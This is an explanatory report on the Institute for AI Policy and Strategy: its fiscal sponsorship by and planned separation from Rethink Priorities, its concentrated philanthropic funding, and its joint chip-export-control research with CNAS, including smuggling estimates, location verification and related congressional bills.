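# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: its ties to Rethink Priorities, its funders, CNAS, GovAI and other Washington think tanks

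## What is IAPS, and is it still part of Rethink Priorities?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan US think tank that researches policy for advanced AI, from today's leading models to possible future systems that surpass human abilities. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes its mission as helping policymakers and industry leaders protect innovation while they handle the largest risks and opportunities where AI meets national security and geopolitics. Its researchers work in three areas. Frontier security deals with AI-related threats to defence and public safety, such as cyberattacks by autonomous systems. Compute policy concerns access to the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs, including enforcement of the US export controls that require a licence to sell such chips abroad. International strategy covers US-China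 competition and the government bodies that countries have set up to deal with AI. IAPS also trains newcomers to the field through a fellowship. Jenny Marron, who previously served at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, is its Executive Director. Leigh Nolan joined its leadership in 2026, and IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director* describes Nolan's 14 years in US national security posts.

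IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities (RP), a research charity founded in 2018 that works on animal welfare, global health and AI, among other causes. RP still had legal responsibility for IAPS in April 2026. IAPS planned to leave that summer and had its own board by August, but neither organisation appears to have announced that the separation is complete. IAPS has also published with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and national security. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale University in 2016, according to its job advertisement *DC Chief of Staff*, and is now a tax-exempt think tank with offices in London and Washington. Neither CNAS nor GovAI has had legal responsibility for IAPS.

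### How fiscal sponsorship works

IAPS is legally tied to RP through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives money, employs staff and takes legal responsibility for a project that has no charity status of its own. A new group can then start work without first incorporating, applying for tax exemption and setting up a payroll. RP offers sponsorship as a paid service through its Special Projects programme, which it launched in July 2022, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile on a nonprofit data site.

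A foundation supports a sponsored project by making a grant to RP. RP can accept the money tax-free because it is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax code's term for a charity. It holds the money for the project and pays the bills. Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an entry in an online database, lists RP as the recipient of a 2025 gift to IAPS. RP also employs the project's staff, either through its own US and UK entities or, in other countries, through an "employer of record", a firm that formally employs people on another organisation's behalf. RP runs payroll and benefits, handles contracts and helps with work visas. Because the project has no separate legal existence, RP also answers to the tax authority for how the project spends its money.

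Rethink Priorities offers these services through its *Special Projects* programme, which advertises fees that typically start at 14% for new projects and vary with a project's needs, complexity and scale. By the end of 2025 the programme had supported 15 projects and spent $19.7 million on their direct costs. Two AI research groups, Epoch and Apollo Research, have already left the programme, so IAPS would not be the first to leave. Neither RP nor IAPS appears to have published the terms of their agreement. The 14% starting fee for new projects is a poor guide to what IAPS paid, because RP created IAPS itself.

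In practice, project leaders make the decisions. When Rethink Priorities invited applications for 2024, it promised that founders would keep "autonomy and decision-making authority" while RP provided operational support and fiduciary oversight, which means ensuring that charitable money is spent lawfully and for charitable purposes. By law, however, a US charity cannot delegate that duty and must keep control of the funds it accepts. Its board can therefore refuse, as a last resort, a payment or contract that the project's leaders want, and the leaders have no equivalent power over the board.

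In April 2026, IAPS's governance page stated that RP's operations department met its operational needs and that it was accountable to RP's board of directors. This accountability does not show that the board chose IAPS's research topics. The best public evidence of who chose them is IAPS's early 2026 job advertisement for a Policy Director. The director sets policy priorities for the next six to twelve months, gives final approval to high-stakes policy products and reports to IAPS's Executive Director. IAPS described no role for RP in this chain of authority. RP's board could presumably have intervened over a publication that put the charity at legal risk, but there is no public sign that it ever did.

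### From research team to think tank

Most of the projects RP has sponsored came from outside, but IAPS came from RP's own AI Governance and Strategy team. Some of its people also came from RP, including Renan Araujo, who now runs the fellowship and other programmes at IAPS and was previously a research manager on AI and emerging technologies at RP.

Rethink Priorities launched IAPS in 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, gave the institute's mission as reducing risks from the development and deployment of frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day. IAPS was to do this through research with concrete recommendations, and by strengthening coordination and the supply of talent in AI governance. It would combine long research projects with quick briefings for decision-makers. Research and talent are still its two main lines of work, but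 IAPS now presents them in terms of national security and American innovation, language the announcement did not use.

Peter Wildeford co-founded both organisations. He started RP with Marcus Davis in 2018 and ran it with him as co-CEO. At IAPS, he held the title of Chief Advisory Executive. For a time, he was a senior figure at IAPS while also co-leading RP, which sponsored it.

RP has classified IAPS in different ways. In November 2023, it named seven projects it was fiscally sponsoring, and IAPS was not among them. The most likely explanation is that RP still treated IAPS as an in-house team, since the sponsorship programme was meant for projects led by outsiders. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) included IAPS among nine early-stage initiatives that Special Projects had supported that year. Yet RP also counted IAPS's research in its own output for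 2025, which it did not do for the other projects it supported administratively. Calling IAPS "fiscally sponsored" in this period is therefore correct, but it understates how much of the institute RP had built itself.

The overlap in leadership ended in stages. Davis became RP's sole CEO, and 2025 was his first full year in the role. RP attributed the change to its own opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. Wildeford stayed at RP to work on AI projects and kept his post at IAPS.

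IAPS then reorganised its leadership in the second half of 2025. Marron, who had joined in October 2024 as Director of Policy and Engagement, became Executive Director, and Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer, responsible for long-term vision and research priorities. In the same announcement, *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, IAPS put Zoe Williams in charge of day-to-day operations and Amanda El-Dakhakhni in charge of the compute policy team.

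Wildeford is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which advocates for AI safety policy in Washington, according to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The profile mentions IAPS only as something he co-founded earlier. The most direct personal link between the leaders of RP and IAPS has therefore probably ended, whether or not the two organisations are still legally linked.

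### Why the two decided to separate

By the end of 2025, RP was telling donors that IAPS would spin out, becoming a separate legal organisation with its own board instead of a sponsored project. The separation would be complete in 2026. When a reader asked why, RP replied that both organisations thought they could have more impact apart. It cited different needs for operational support as one of several considerations, but did not specify the others. RP also acknowledged that the coming spin-out and changing US compliance requirements had put extra demands on its operations.

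Size helps explain those different needs. IAPS's job advertisement *Finance Manager* (January 16, 2026) projected an annual budget of about $10 million and about 50 staff by the end of the year. Rethink Priorities put its own core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million, excluding IAPS and its other sponsored projects. IAPS was thus on course to spend more than the core of the charity that housed it. RP's Special Projects team, which exists to serve small new groups, had five staff.

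IAPS also wanted legal entities in the US and the UK so that it could hire people and sponsor work visas in both countries. The finance manager would be its first dedicated finance employee and would build the accounting systems for both entities, with help from RP's finance team during the transition. IAPS gave summer 2026 as the date of the spin-out, which is the most specific timetable either organisation has made public.

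### Rethink Priorities' new AI team

While RP was preparing to separate from IAPS, it was also planning a new AI Strategy team, due to start in 2026. This led the same reader to ask why RP would rebuild what it had just let go. RP answered that plenty of useful work on AI falls outside the Washington-centred policy work that IAPS mainly does. It thought it might have an advantage in helping new groups get started and in opening up new research questions.

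Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, the job advertisement for the team's leader (deadline February 8, 2026), describes a team that would look for gaps in the work on "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The team would write strategic analysis for funders, policymakers and founders of new projects, and work with Special Projects to assess and support new organisations. An IAPS researcher might draft a proposal for enforcing chip export controls and take it to congressional staff, while a member of the RP team would be more likely to ask whether enough people were working on such proposals and whether somebody should start a group to do so.

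The boundary is less clear in some of RP's other descriptions. In its plans for 2026, RP promised "actionable research on AI governance, policy, and strategy" for funders, governments and like-minded institutions, and much of IAPS's work would fit that phrase. Serious duplication is unlikely, at least at first, because RP's team would be much smaller than IAPS. RP was seeking $270,000 to establish the team and $525,000 to run it at full size, and the larger sum is about a twentieth of the budget IAPS expected.

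### The legal position in December 2026

The most recent dated public statement that RP sponsors IAPS is the April 2026 version of the governance page. Later evidence suggests that the separation was moving forward, but none of it shows that IAPS had become independent by early December.

The strongest sign of a spin-out is IAPS's new board. By August 2026, the profile *Abraham Rowe* on the institute's website listed Rowe as Treasurer and Director on its board. Sponsored projects sometimes have advisory boards, but a treasurer is normally an officer of a corporation, so the title suggests that IAPS had formed a legal entity or was about to. To complete a spin-out, RP would also have to transfer the staff contracts, unspent grants and legal obligations, and the board's existence does not show that it had. Personal ties could remain after the legal ones end, since Rowe was previously RP's chief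 operating officer. He was also GovAI's director of operations.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence. The January advertisement for the finance post included a notice that RP sponsored IAPS, while IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, which had a deadline of September 8, 2026, did not. IAPS had also left the notice out of an advertisement for a policy director early in the year, when RP was certainly still its sponsor, so its absence doesn't show that the sponsorship had ended. Offices are also weak evidence. IAPS had a new 45-seat office in Washington by late summer, and its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offered fellows space in a London office too. Both fit the plan for separate US and UK entities, but a sponsored project can also have offices.

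Tax records cannot yet show whether IAPS has left RP. US charities file financial returns once a year, and those that keep their accounts by calendar year have until May 2027 to file for 2026. If the spin-out went ahead in the summer as planned, the 2026 returns should show RP's spending on IAPS ending and a new organisation reporting its own income and staff.

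## Who pays for IAPS, and what does that mean for its independence?

About 93% of the grant money funders have disclosed giving to IAPS came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The rest came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants, many of them paid by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. There is no public sign that any funder has dictated IAPS's conclusions. But IAPS would probably have to shrink sharply if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, and IAPS's leaders must know that when they choose what to work on.

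### The known grants

The largest grant to IAPS, made in April 2025, was $11,510,081 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The money was for general support rather than a named project. Good Ventures also lists a January 2024 grant for salaries, other running costs and researcher development, and Open Philanthropy added a smaller one for the same purpose in April 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for IAPS every year since.

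| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Legal recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $3,011,895 | Salaries and running costs | RP, as sponsor |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $828,049 | Salaries and running costs | RP, as sponsor |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $183,000 | General support | RP |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $11,510,081 over two years | General support | RP, as sponsor |
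| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | $572,000, including $300,000 in matching money | General support | RP |
| 2026 | Moskovitz, through SFF | $465,000 | General support | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Inc. |
| 2026 | Tallinn, through SFF | $10,000 | General support | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Inc. |

Open Philanthropy named only IAPS as the grantee, but RP would have received the money as IAPS's sponsor. Other totals circulate because Open Philanthropy first reported the January 2024 grant as $2,916,898 and raised the figure that July.

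By the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed its 2026 grant, IAPS had its own corporation that could be named as the recipient of charitable money. The fund expected to announce the main results of that round in September 2026, which fits the planned summer spin-out from Rethink Priorities, but the grant does not show that the separation was complete.

IAPS may not have received the full amount in SFF's 2025 figure. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, $300,000 of it was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave. Pledges in that round matched each outside dollar with, for example, $0.50, $1 or $3, so to claim the full $300,000 IAPS would have had to raise $600,000 at the lowest of these rates or $100,000 at the highest. SFF introduced matching partly to make the groups it supports more independent.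 Whether IAPS claimed the money is not public.

The table excludes two earlier payments from Open Philanthropy to RP. The first was $612,185 for research on AI governance, under a contract that dates from 2022 or earlier. RP had not yet launched IAPS, and the money was for specific research rather than for supporting an organisation. The second, in 2024, was $2.1 million for five research programmes and IAPS. Open Philanthropy did not say how much was for each, so adding the whole sum to IAPS's total would count money meant for work on animal welfare and global health. Even if IAPS had received all of it, Open Philanthropy's share of the disclosed money would rise only from 92.6% to 93.4%.

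### How far IAPS depends on one funder

Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to $15,350,025, and the SFF grants to $1,230,000 if IAPS claimed all the matching money. SFF was a second, independent source of support in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 Moskovitz supplied 98% of what it recommended for IAPS. With that gift included, about 95% of the combined total is linked to Moskovitz, assuming that Good Ventures also paid the April 2024 grant. Tallinn's share is less than 5%.

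Open Philanthropy's support also grew quickly. It awarded $3,839,944 in 2024, and its 2025 grant works out at about $5.76 million a year. That is an increase of 50% if the 2024 grants covered twelve months, or 87% if they had to last the fifteen months until the next grant.

These shares are based only on disclosed grants, so they leave out individual donors, any government money and any foundation that does not publish its giving. The missing part could be large, because the known grants would cover only about $6.2 million of the $10 million that IAPS expected to spend in 2026. The other $3.8 million might have come from savings, undisclosed donors or a further Coefficient Giving grant, although Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced one. IAPS may also have spent less than it planned. If other donors filled the whole gap, Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant would pay for about 58%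 of the budget. That is well below 93%, but still more than most organisations could lose without cutting staff.

The 2025 grant should run out around April 2027, so IAPS is probably seeking a renewal now, just as it takes on the costs of separate US and UK entities. A refusal would hurt IAPS more now than at any time since its launch.

### What IAPS promises about its funding

IAPS has published two different accounts of the money it accepts. In the shorter one, IAPS says it refuses money from for-profit organisations and any other funding it believes might compromise its intellectual independence, and that its work is "funded solely by non-profit philanthropic organizations and individual donors." The longer one also lists an "allied government" as a funder, so the two cannot both be accurate for the same period.

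The shorter version is probably older, because Rethink Priorities announced the same ban on for-profit money when it launched IAPS in 2023. The order is not certain, though, since IAPS published the shorter version beside the notice that RP sponsored the institute, and that notice was still on the IAPS website in April 2026.

It is unclear which government paid, how much it gave or what the money was for. This matters because IAPS studies allied governments' AI institutions and recommends US export controls that affect allied chip industries. Government funding for a training event would raise few concerns, but a government that paid for research on export controls might have a direct stake in the findings.

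The ban on for-profit money may also have weakened. In a submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, IAPS (2025) wrote that it did not accept funding that "could compromise the integrity of its research", without mentioning companies. Under this wording, IAPS could accept a gift from a chip maker if it judged the gift harmless, which the older rule would have prohibited outright. But this was a short description in a longer document, so IAPS may just have abbreviated its policy.

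IAPS also promises to keep editorial control of its work and not to lobby for donors. These promises help protect it from a funder who wants to change a finding or use the institute's contacts in Congress. They offer less protection for its choice of subjects, since a think tank can fully control every paper it publishes and still avoid starting papers that its main funder would not value. IAPS also judges for itself whether a gift threatens its independence. That has become harder as its largest funder's share has grown, because turning down more than half the budget, unlike turning down a $20,000 donation, would mean dismissing staff.

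Even a strict ban on company money would leave some financial links to the AI industry. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depended on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic had gone public by late November. Donors with such investments could lose money if AI companies were strictly regulated. But their giving does not suggest they are protecting their investments. In SFF's 2026 round, Tallinn gave $1,017,000 and Moskovitz $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

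### Does the money shape the agenda?

A funder can influence a think tank without asking it for anything. In its *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline, Coefficient Giving sought work that would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A director planning next year's research can see from such a call which proposals would help with a renewal. Funding can also affect hiring. An institute that expects to be paid for work on catastrophic risk will recruit people who care about it, and they will later propose more of it. After a few years, nobody on the staff would suggest a project on a subject such as AI and copyright, even though nobody had ruled it out.

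Open Philanthropy's relationship with RP's AI researchers began with a contract. Open Philanthropy was RP's client and expected the research to help inform its own grantmaking on AI policy. Its later grants to IAPS did not have that purpose.

The best argument for IAPS's independence is that general support leaves the agenda to the grantee. The 2025 grant let IAPS move money between teams without asking Open Philanthropy to approve each project. IAPS may have used this freedom. Open Philanthropy described it in both 2024 and 2025 as working on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance. IAPS now lists three main areas, with frontier security in place of standards. But this is weak evidence of independence, because frontier security fits Open Philanthropy's interest in the risks of advanced AI at least as well as standards did.

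IAPS's shift to the language of national security is harder to explain by its funding, because Open Philanthropy kept listing its grants to IAPS under "potential risks from advanced AI". The audience in Washington is a more likely cause. The 2025 submission, for example, offered the government ways to build trust in American AI and deny advantages to adversaries. Because officials can ignore a think tank's advice, they may influence how it writes as much as its funders do.

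A simpler explanation for the agreement between IAPS and its funder is that Open Philanthropy may have chosen IAPS because its researchers already cared about the same problems. A list of IAPS's publications is not enough to tell whether the funding influenced its research, because either explanation would lead to work on the subjects Open Philanthropy favours.

Timing would be better evidence. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities and IAPS followed within a few months, especially just before a grant renewal, that would suggest influence. If IAPS changed first, or kept a line of work that the funder had stopped supporting, that would suggest independence. Grant applications and progress reports would show whether IAPS had promised particular topics in return for "general" support. Records of abandoned projects would be even more useful, because this kind of influence mostly affects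 work that is never published. These documents don't seem to be public.

Outsiders could test IAPS's independence by looking at its research on on-chip governance, which means using security features built into AI chips to enforce or check rules on their use. IAPS includes this in its compute work under the name "hardware-enabled mechanisms", and its donors have paid other groups to develop the technology. In 2024, SFF ran a separate round for it, in which Tallinn gave $1,094,000 to the engineering firm Amodo Design. In 2026, Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave $598,000 to TamperSec for hardware security that could help verify how AI is used and protect models from theft. If IAPS published a report concluding that such features were unworkable, the report would count against projects its own donors support, and if IAPS then kept its funding, that would be better evidence of independence than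 any written policy.

### The same funders at GovAI and CNAS

Open Philanthropy has funded IAPS, GovAI and CNAS, and it was already funding GovAI and CNAS before RP launched IAPS in 2023. IAPS probably could not carry on with most of its work without Open Philanthropy's support, but CNAS could, because it is older and its donors include companies and governments.

GovAI and IAPS also share SFF as a funder. Tallinn gave GovAI $5,000 in the second half of 2023, and SFF recommended $756,000 for it in 2025, of which $696,000 was matching money. In 2026 SFF recommended $826,000, including $274,000 in matching money, all from Tallinn. CNAS does not appear among the recipients of SFF's main rounds from 2024 to 2026.

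IAPS and GovAI share a funder in SFF, but different evaluators favored them in its 2025 round. Independent evaluators, divided into panels called Main, Freedom and Fairness, estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The Freedom panel, whose named members were the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethicist Nell Watson, accounted for $538,000 of the $572,000 recommended for IAPS, but only $7,000 of GovAI's $756,000. The Fairness panel recommended $318,000 for GovAI and nothing for IAPS. Most of the remainder for GovAI came from a calculated average of all the evaluators' views.

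In 2026 Tallinn gave GovAI more than 80 times as much as he gave IAPS, while Moskovitz supported IAPS through SFF and gave GovAI nothing by that route. Sharing a funder is also weak evidence that groups coordinate, because the money reaches so many of them. SFF supported more than 100 recipients in 2026, and Moskovitz gave to both the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and PauseAI Global, although the two would disagree about much of AI policy.

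## What have IAPS and CNAS published together, and what came of it?

IAPS researchers and fellows co-wrote four papers on AI chips that CNAS published between October 2023 and June 2025. The papers cover how smugglers get advanced chips into China and how features built into the chips could help stop them. Two of the papers' recommendations appear in bills before Congress. IAPS says its research contributed to both. That is plausible for one, but the other bill predates the first joint paper to recommend its main idea.

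CNAS's technology programme, which advises US and allied policymakers on competition with China, brought readers in defence and staff who knew Congress to the joint work. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the programme and co-wrote one of the papers, had been a senior aide to a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. IAPS contributed researchers with technical training who specialised in chips. Erich Grunewald, who worked on two of the papers, used to be a programmer. Onni Aarne, who worked on another, is an expert on checking where chips are, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*.

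Tim Fist co-wrote all four papers, and nobody else worked on more than two. Fist came to CNAS as a fellow from Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. By December 2024, Fist had moved to an adjunct post at CNAS, usually a part-time role, and was also a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank on innovation policy. By June 2025, Fist was directing IFP's work on emerging technology. The last paper therefore probably had no author on CNAS's regular staff.

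### From inspecting chips to building rules into them

The joint work began with IAPS's own research. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), published on October 4, examined smuggling routes, quantities and countermeasures. Twenty days later, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a shorter paper by Fist and Grunewald that built on earlier research by both. They guessed that only hundreds of banned chips would reach China that year, but thought a determined effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands a year.

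Fist and Grunewald mainly proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export controls, keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample at short notice. A small sample would be enough to detect large-scale smuggling. Suppose there are 1 million controlled chips abroad and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, or 1%. Each random check then has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is still where it should be. After 229 checks, the chance that every check has missed is about 10% (0.99^229 ≈ 0.1). In general, the number of checks needed is ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S), where S is the number of chips abroad, N is the number smuggled and p is the required chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. To have a 90% chance in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year. Fist and Grunewald thought a pilot could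 cost less than $1 million.

Inspections need staff, however, and more chips abroad mean more checks. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS proposed building some of the enforcement into the chips themselves, an approach called on-chip governance. Their example design puts a security module on every advanced AI chip. The module checks that the chip has approved, up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a valid operating licence. If either check fails, the chip stops working. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically and could refuse if the owner had obtained the chip illegally. A protected area of the processor would also let owners prove facts about their work, such as how much computation they used to train a model, without revealing their data.

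AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of these features. But companies do not usually design the features to resist a skilled attacker who has the chip in hand, as the buyer of a smuggled chip would. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough. The government could promise chip makers better access to export markets if they did this work.

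Fist and Chilukuri returned to the subject in December 2024 with *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a CNAS paper they wrote with Tao Burga, who worked on it as an IAPS fellow. It compares three mechanisms. The first limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer cannot combine exported chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. The second makes a chip slow down or switch off once it has done the work its licence allows. The third is location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is where its buyer says it is. Fist, Chilukuri and Burga thought governments could use country-level location checks immediately, but that the more ambitious mechanisms needed further research.

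### How location verification works

IAPS had published its own design for location verification in May 2024, in a paper by Asher Brass and Aarne. IAPS says the method preserves privacy, is reasonably tamper-proof and can work on existing chips. Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only version would take less than $1 million of investment, a figure that Fist, Burga and Chilukuri repeated in their paper for CNAS.

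The method relies on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, or "ping". The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server.

Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore pings one of them. The signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Even if the chip answered instantly, the signal had only 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Hainan island, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 30 milliseconds would allow a distance of up to 3,000 km, which includes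 much of southern China. That would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that the chip was in China, because a slow network could also cause the delay.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The signature stops a smuggler from using another computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place. But if the smuggler extracted the secret key, that computer could sign the replies while the chip ran in China.

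It also provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. In a 2026 report for IAPS, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar acknowledged this gap and suggested pings as a first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

### The 2025 smuggling estimate

By 2025, Grunewald and Fist believed that smuggling had grown enormously. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given only a 50% chance that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500. If the new estimate is right, smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for training AI, with a median of 10%.

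They gave four reasons for believing that smuggling was widespread:

- China has a long history of obtaining US technology despite export restrictions.
- Its AI companies have a strong motive, because banned US chips perform better than the chips they can buy legally.
- Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling.
- The authors found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

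The history and the motive make smuggling likely, but only the news reports and listings help to show its scale. In one reported case, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a shell company and rented space in a local data centre, so that the chips would be there if Nvidia staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. The listings are weaker evidence, since some were probably fake.

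The median of 140,000 comes from a model, not a count of known cases. Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes, drawing each input at random from a range they thought plausible.

| Smuggling route | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies that buy from resellers | Sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
| Shell companies that buy from resellers | Chips sold by each seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
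| Cloud companies that act as fronts | Number of companies | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud companies that act as fronts | Chips bought by each company per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies that act as fronts | Share of chips sent on to China | 40% to 99% |

They gave a 75% chance that shell companies were the only major route, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

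The range is so wide because the uncertainties multiply. For shell companies alone, the lowest inputs give about 7,800 chips a year (38 × 17 × 12) and the highest give 1.8 million. Most of this spread comes from sales per seller, where the highest input is almost 60 times the lowest.

Grunewald and Fist had little evidence for that input. They knew of about 70 sellers, and news reports suggested that the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, or only 14,000 in total. They used this average as the bottom of their range, because some single orders were for 2,000 chips or more and journalists might have missed the biggest smugglers. That is reasonable, but it makes the median depend heavily on sales nobody has observed. The evidence for more than 10,000 smuggled chips is much stronger than the evidence for any figure near 140,000. They offered the estimate as a guide for setting priorities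 until there was better data.

They made six recommendations. Chip companies should check their buyers more thoroughly and add location verification to their chips. BIS should require owners to report foreign transfers of more than 100 controlled chips. The Commerce Department should work with intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks. Congress should reward whistleblowers, let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf, and raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. Only about $55 million of BIS's budget was for enforcement, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported deals.

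### Did this work shape the two bills?

In its review of 2025, IAPS wrote that two bills incorporated its research: the Chip Security Act, on location verification, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, on a whistleblower programme at BIS. Bills rarely cite the research behind them, but we can partly check the claim against the dates and contents of these two.

The claim is plausible for the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, a year after IAPS published its design and five months after Fist, Burga and Chilukuri recommended location checks. As Grunewald and Fist described it, the original bill would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months. Exporters would then have had to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside countries of concern. These requirements are close to what the researchers had proposed. But the research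 organisation RAND had also published on chip-based enforcement, and GovAI on computing power more broadly, so Congress could have taken the idea from several places.

The bill later moved away from the papers. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year before the requirement takes effect and lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" on-site audits (Rehman, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objected that owners could see such audits coming and move incriminating evidence beforehand. The Malaysian case suggests that this is a serious weakness, since the broker there had planned for inspections. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 scheme would have been harder to cheat, because BIS would have picked chips at random and given their owners little notice.

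By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that might be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's was the last approval three such bills needed. But the defence bill's final text was still to come, so the Chip Security Act might still be changed or left out.

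The evidence is weaker for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in the Senate as *S. 1473* on April 10, 2025. Grunewald and Fist recommended a whistleblower programme two months later, in a paper that already discussed the bill. None of the three earlier joint papers had recommended one. The idea therefore cannot have come from the joint papers, though IAPS may have suggested it to Senate staff in private or in other work.

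The Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in 2026. Under the bill, whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines the government collected because of their information. They could report anonymously and would not have to be US citizens, and the Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. The bill resembles what Grunewald and Fist wanted, but both follow the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which already pays awards of 10% to 30%. The resemblance therefore does not show that IAPS influenced the senators.

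IAPS may have done more to help the bill once it existed. Grunewald (2025) publicly argued for such a programme that June in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*. Representative Thomas Kean introduced a House version in November 2025, but congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* lists no progress on it since.

### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the bill's requirements, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

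Fist, Burga and Chilukuri had already given a technical answer in their paper for CNAS. Nvidia's H100 chips came with an early version of software that lets a chip prove nobody has compromised it, and they thought this might provide the core of a location check. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia agrees that the check is feasible. The complaint that it is untested is stronger. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri accepted that existing security features would need strengthening against well-resourced attackers, and they warned that rushing them into use could force a choice between security and usability. Even if a company can add the feature, an attacker might still defeat it by extracting a chip's key.

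Customers might also worry that a location check would let the US government spy on them. The authors recognised this danger and cited the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a back door that gave officials access to private data. Grunewald and Fist answered that a ping shows only roughly where a chip is and gives its designer no access to other data. Under their proposal, the owner would also decide when to run the check. But the government could make regular checks a condition of importing chips, so an owner who refused might be unable to buy more.

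Grunewald and Fist conceded that stricter checks on buyers would cost exporters money, but pointed out that Nvidia had net income of $30 billion in fiscal 2024. They also argued that strong US demand would let Nvidia replace risky foreign customers with domestic ones.

### How close is the relationship?

CNAS published all four papers but takes no institutional positions, so they represent only their authors' views. Open Philanthropy, IAPS's main funder, also supported the CNAS projects behind the 2023 and 2025 papers. DALHAP Investments funded the December 2024 paper through RAND.

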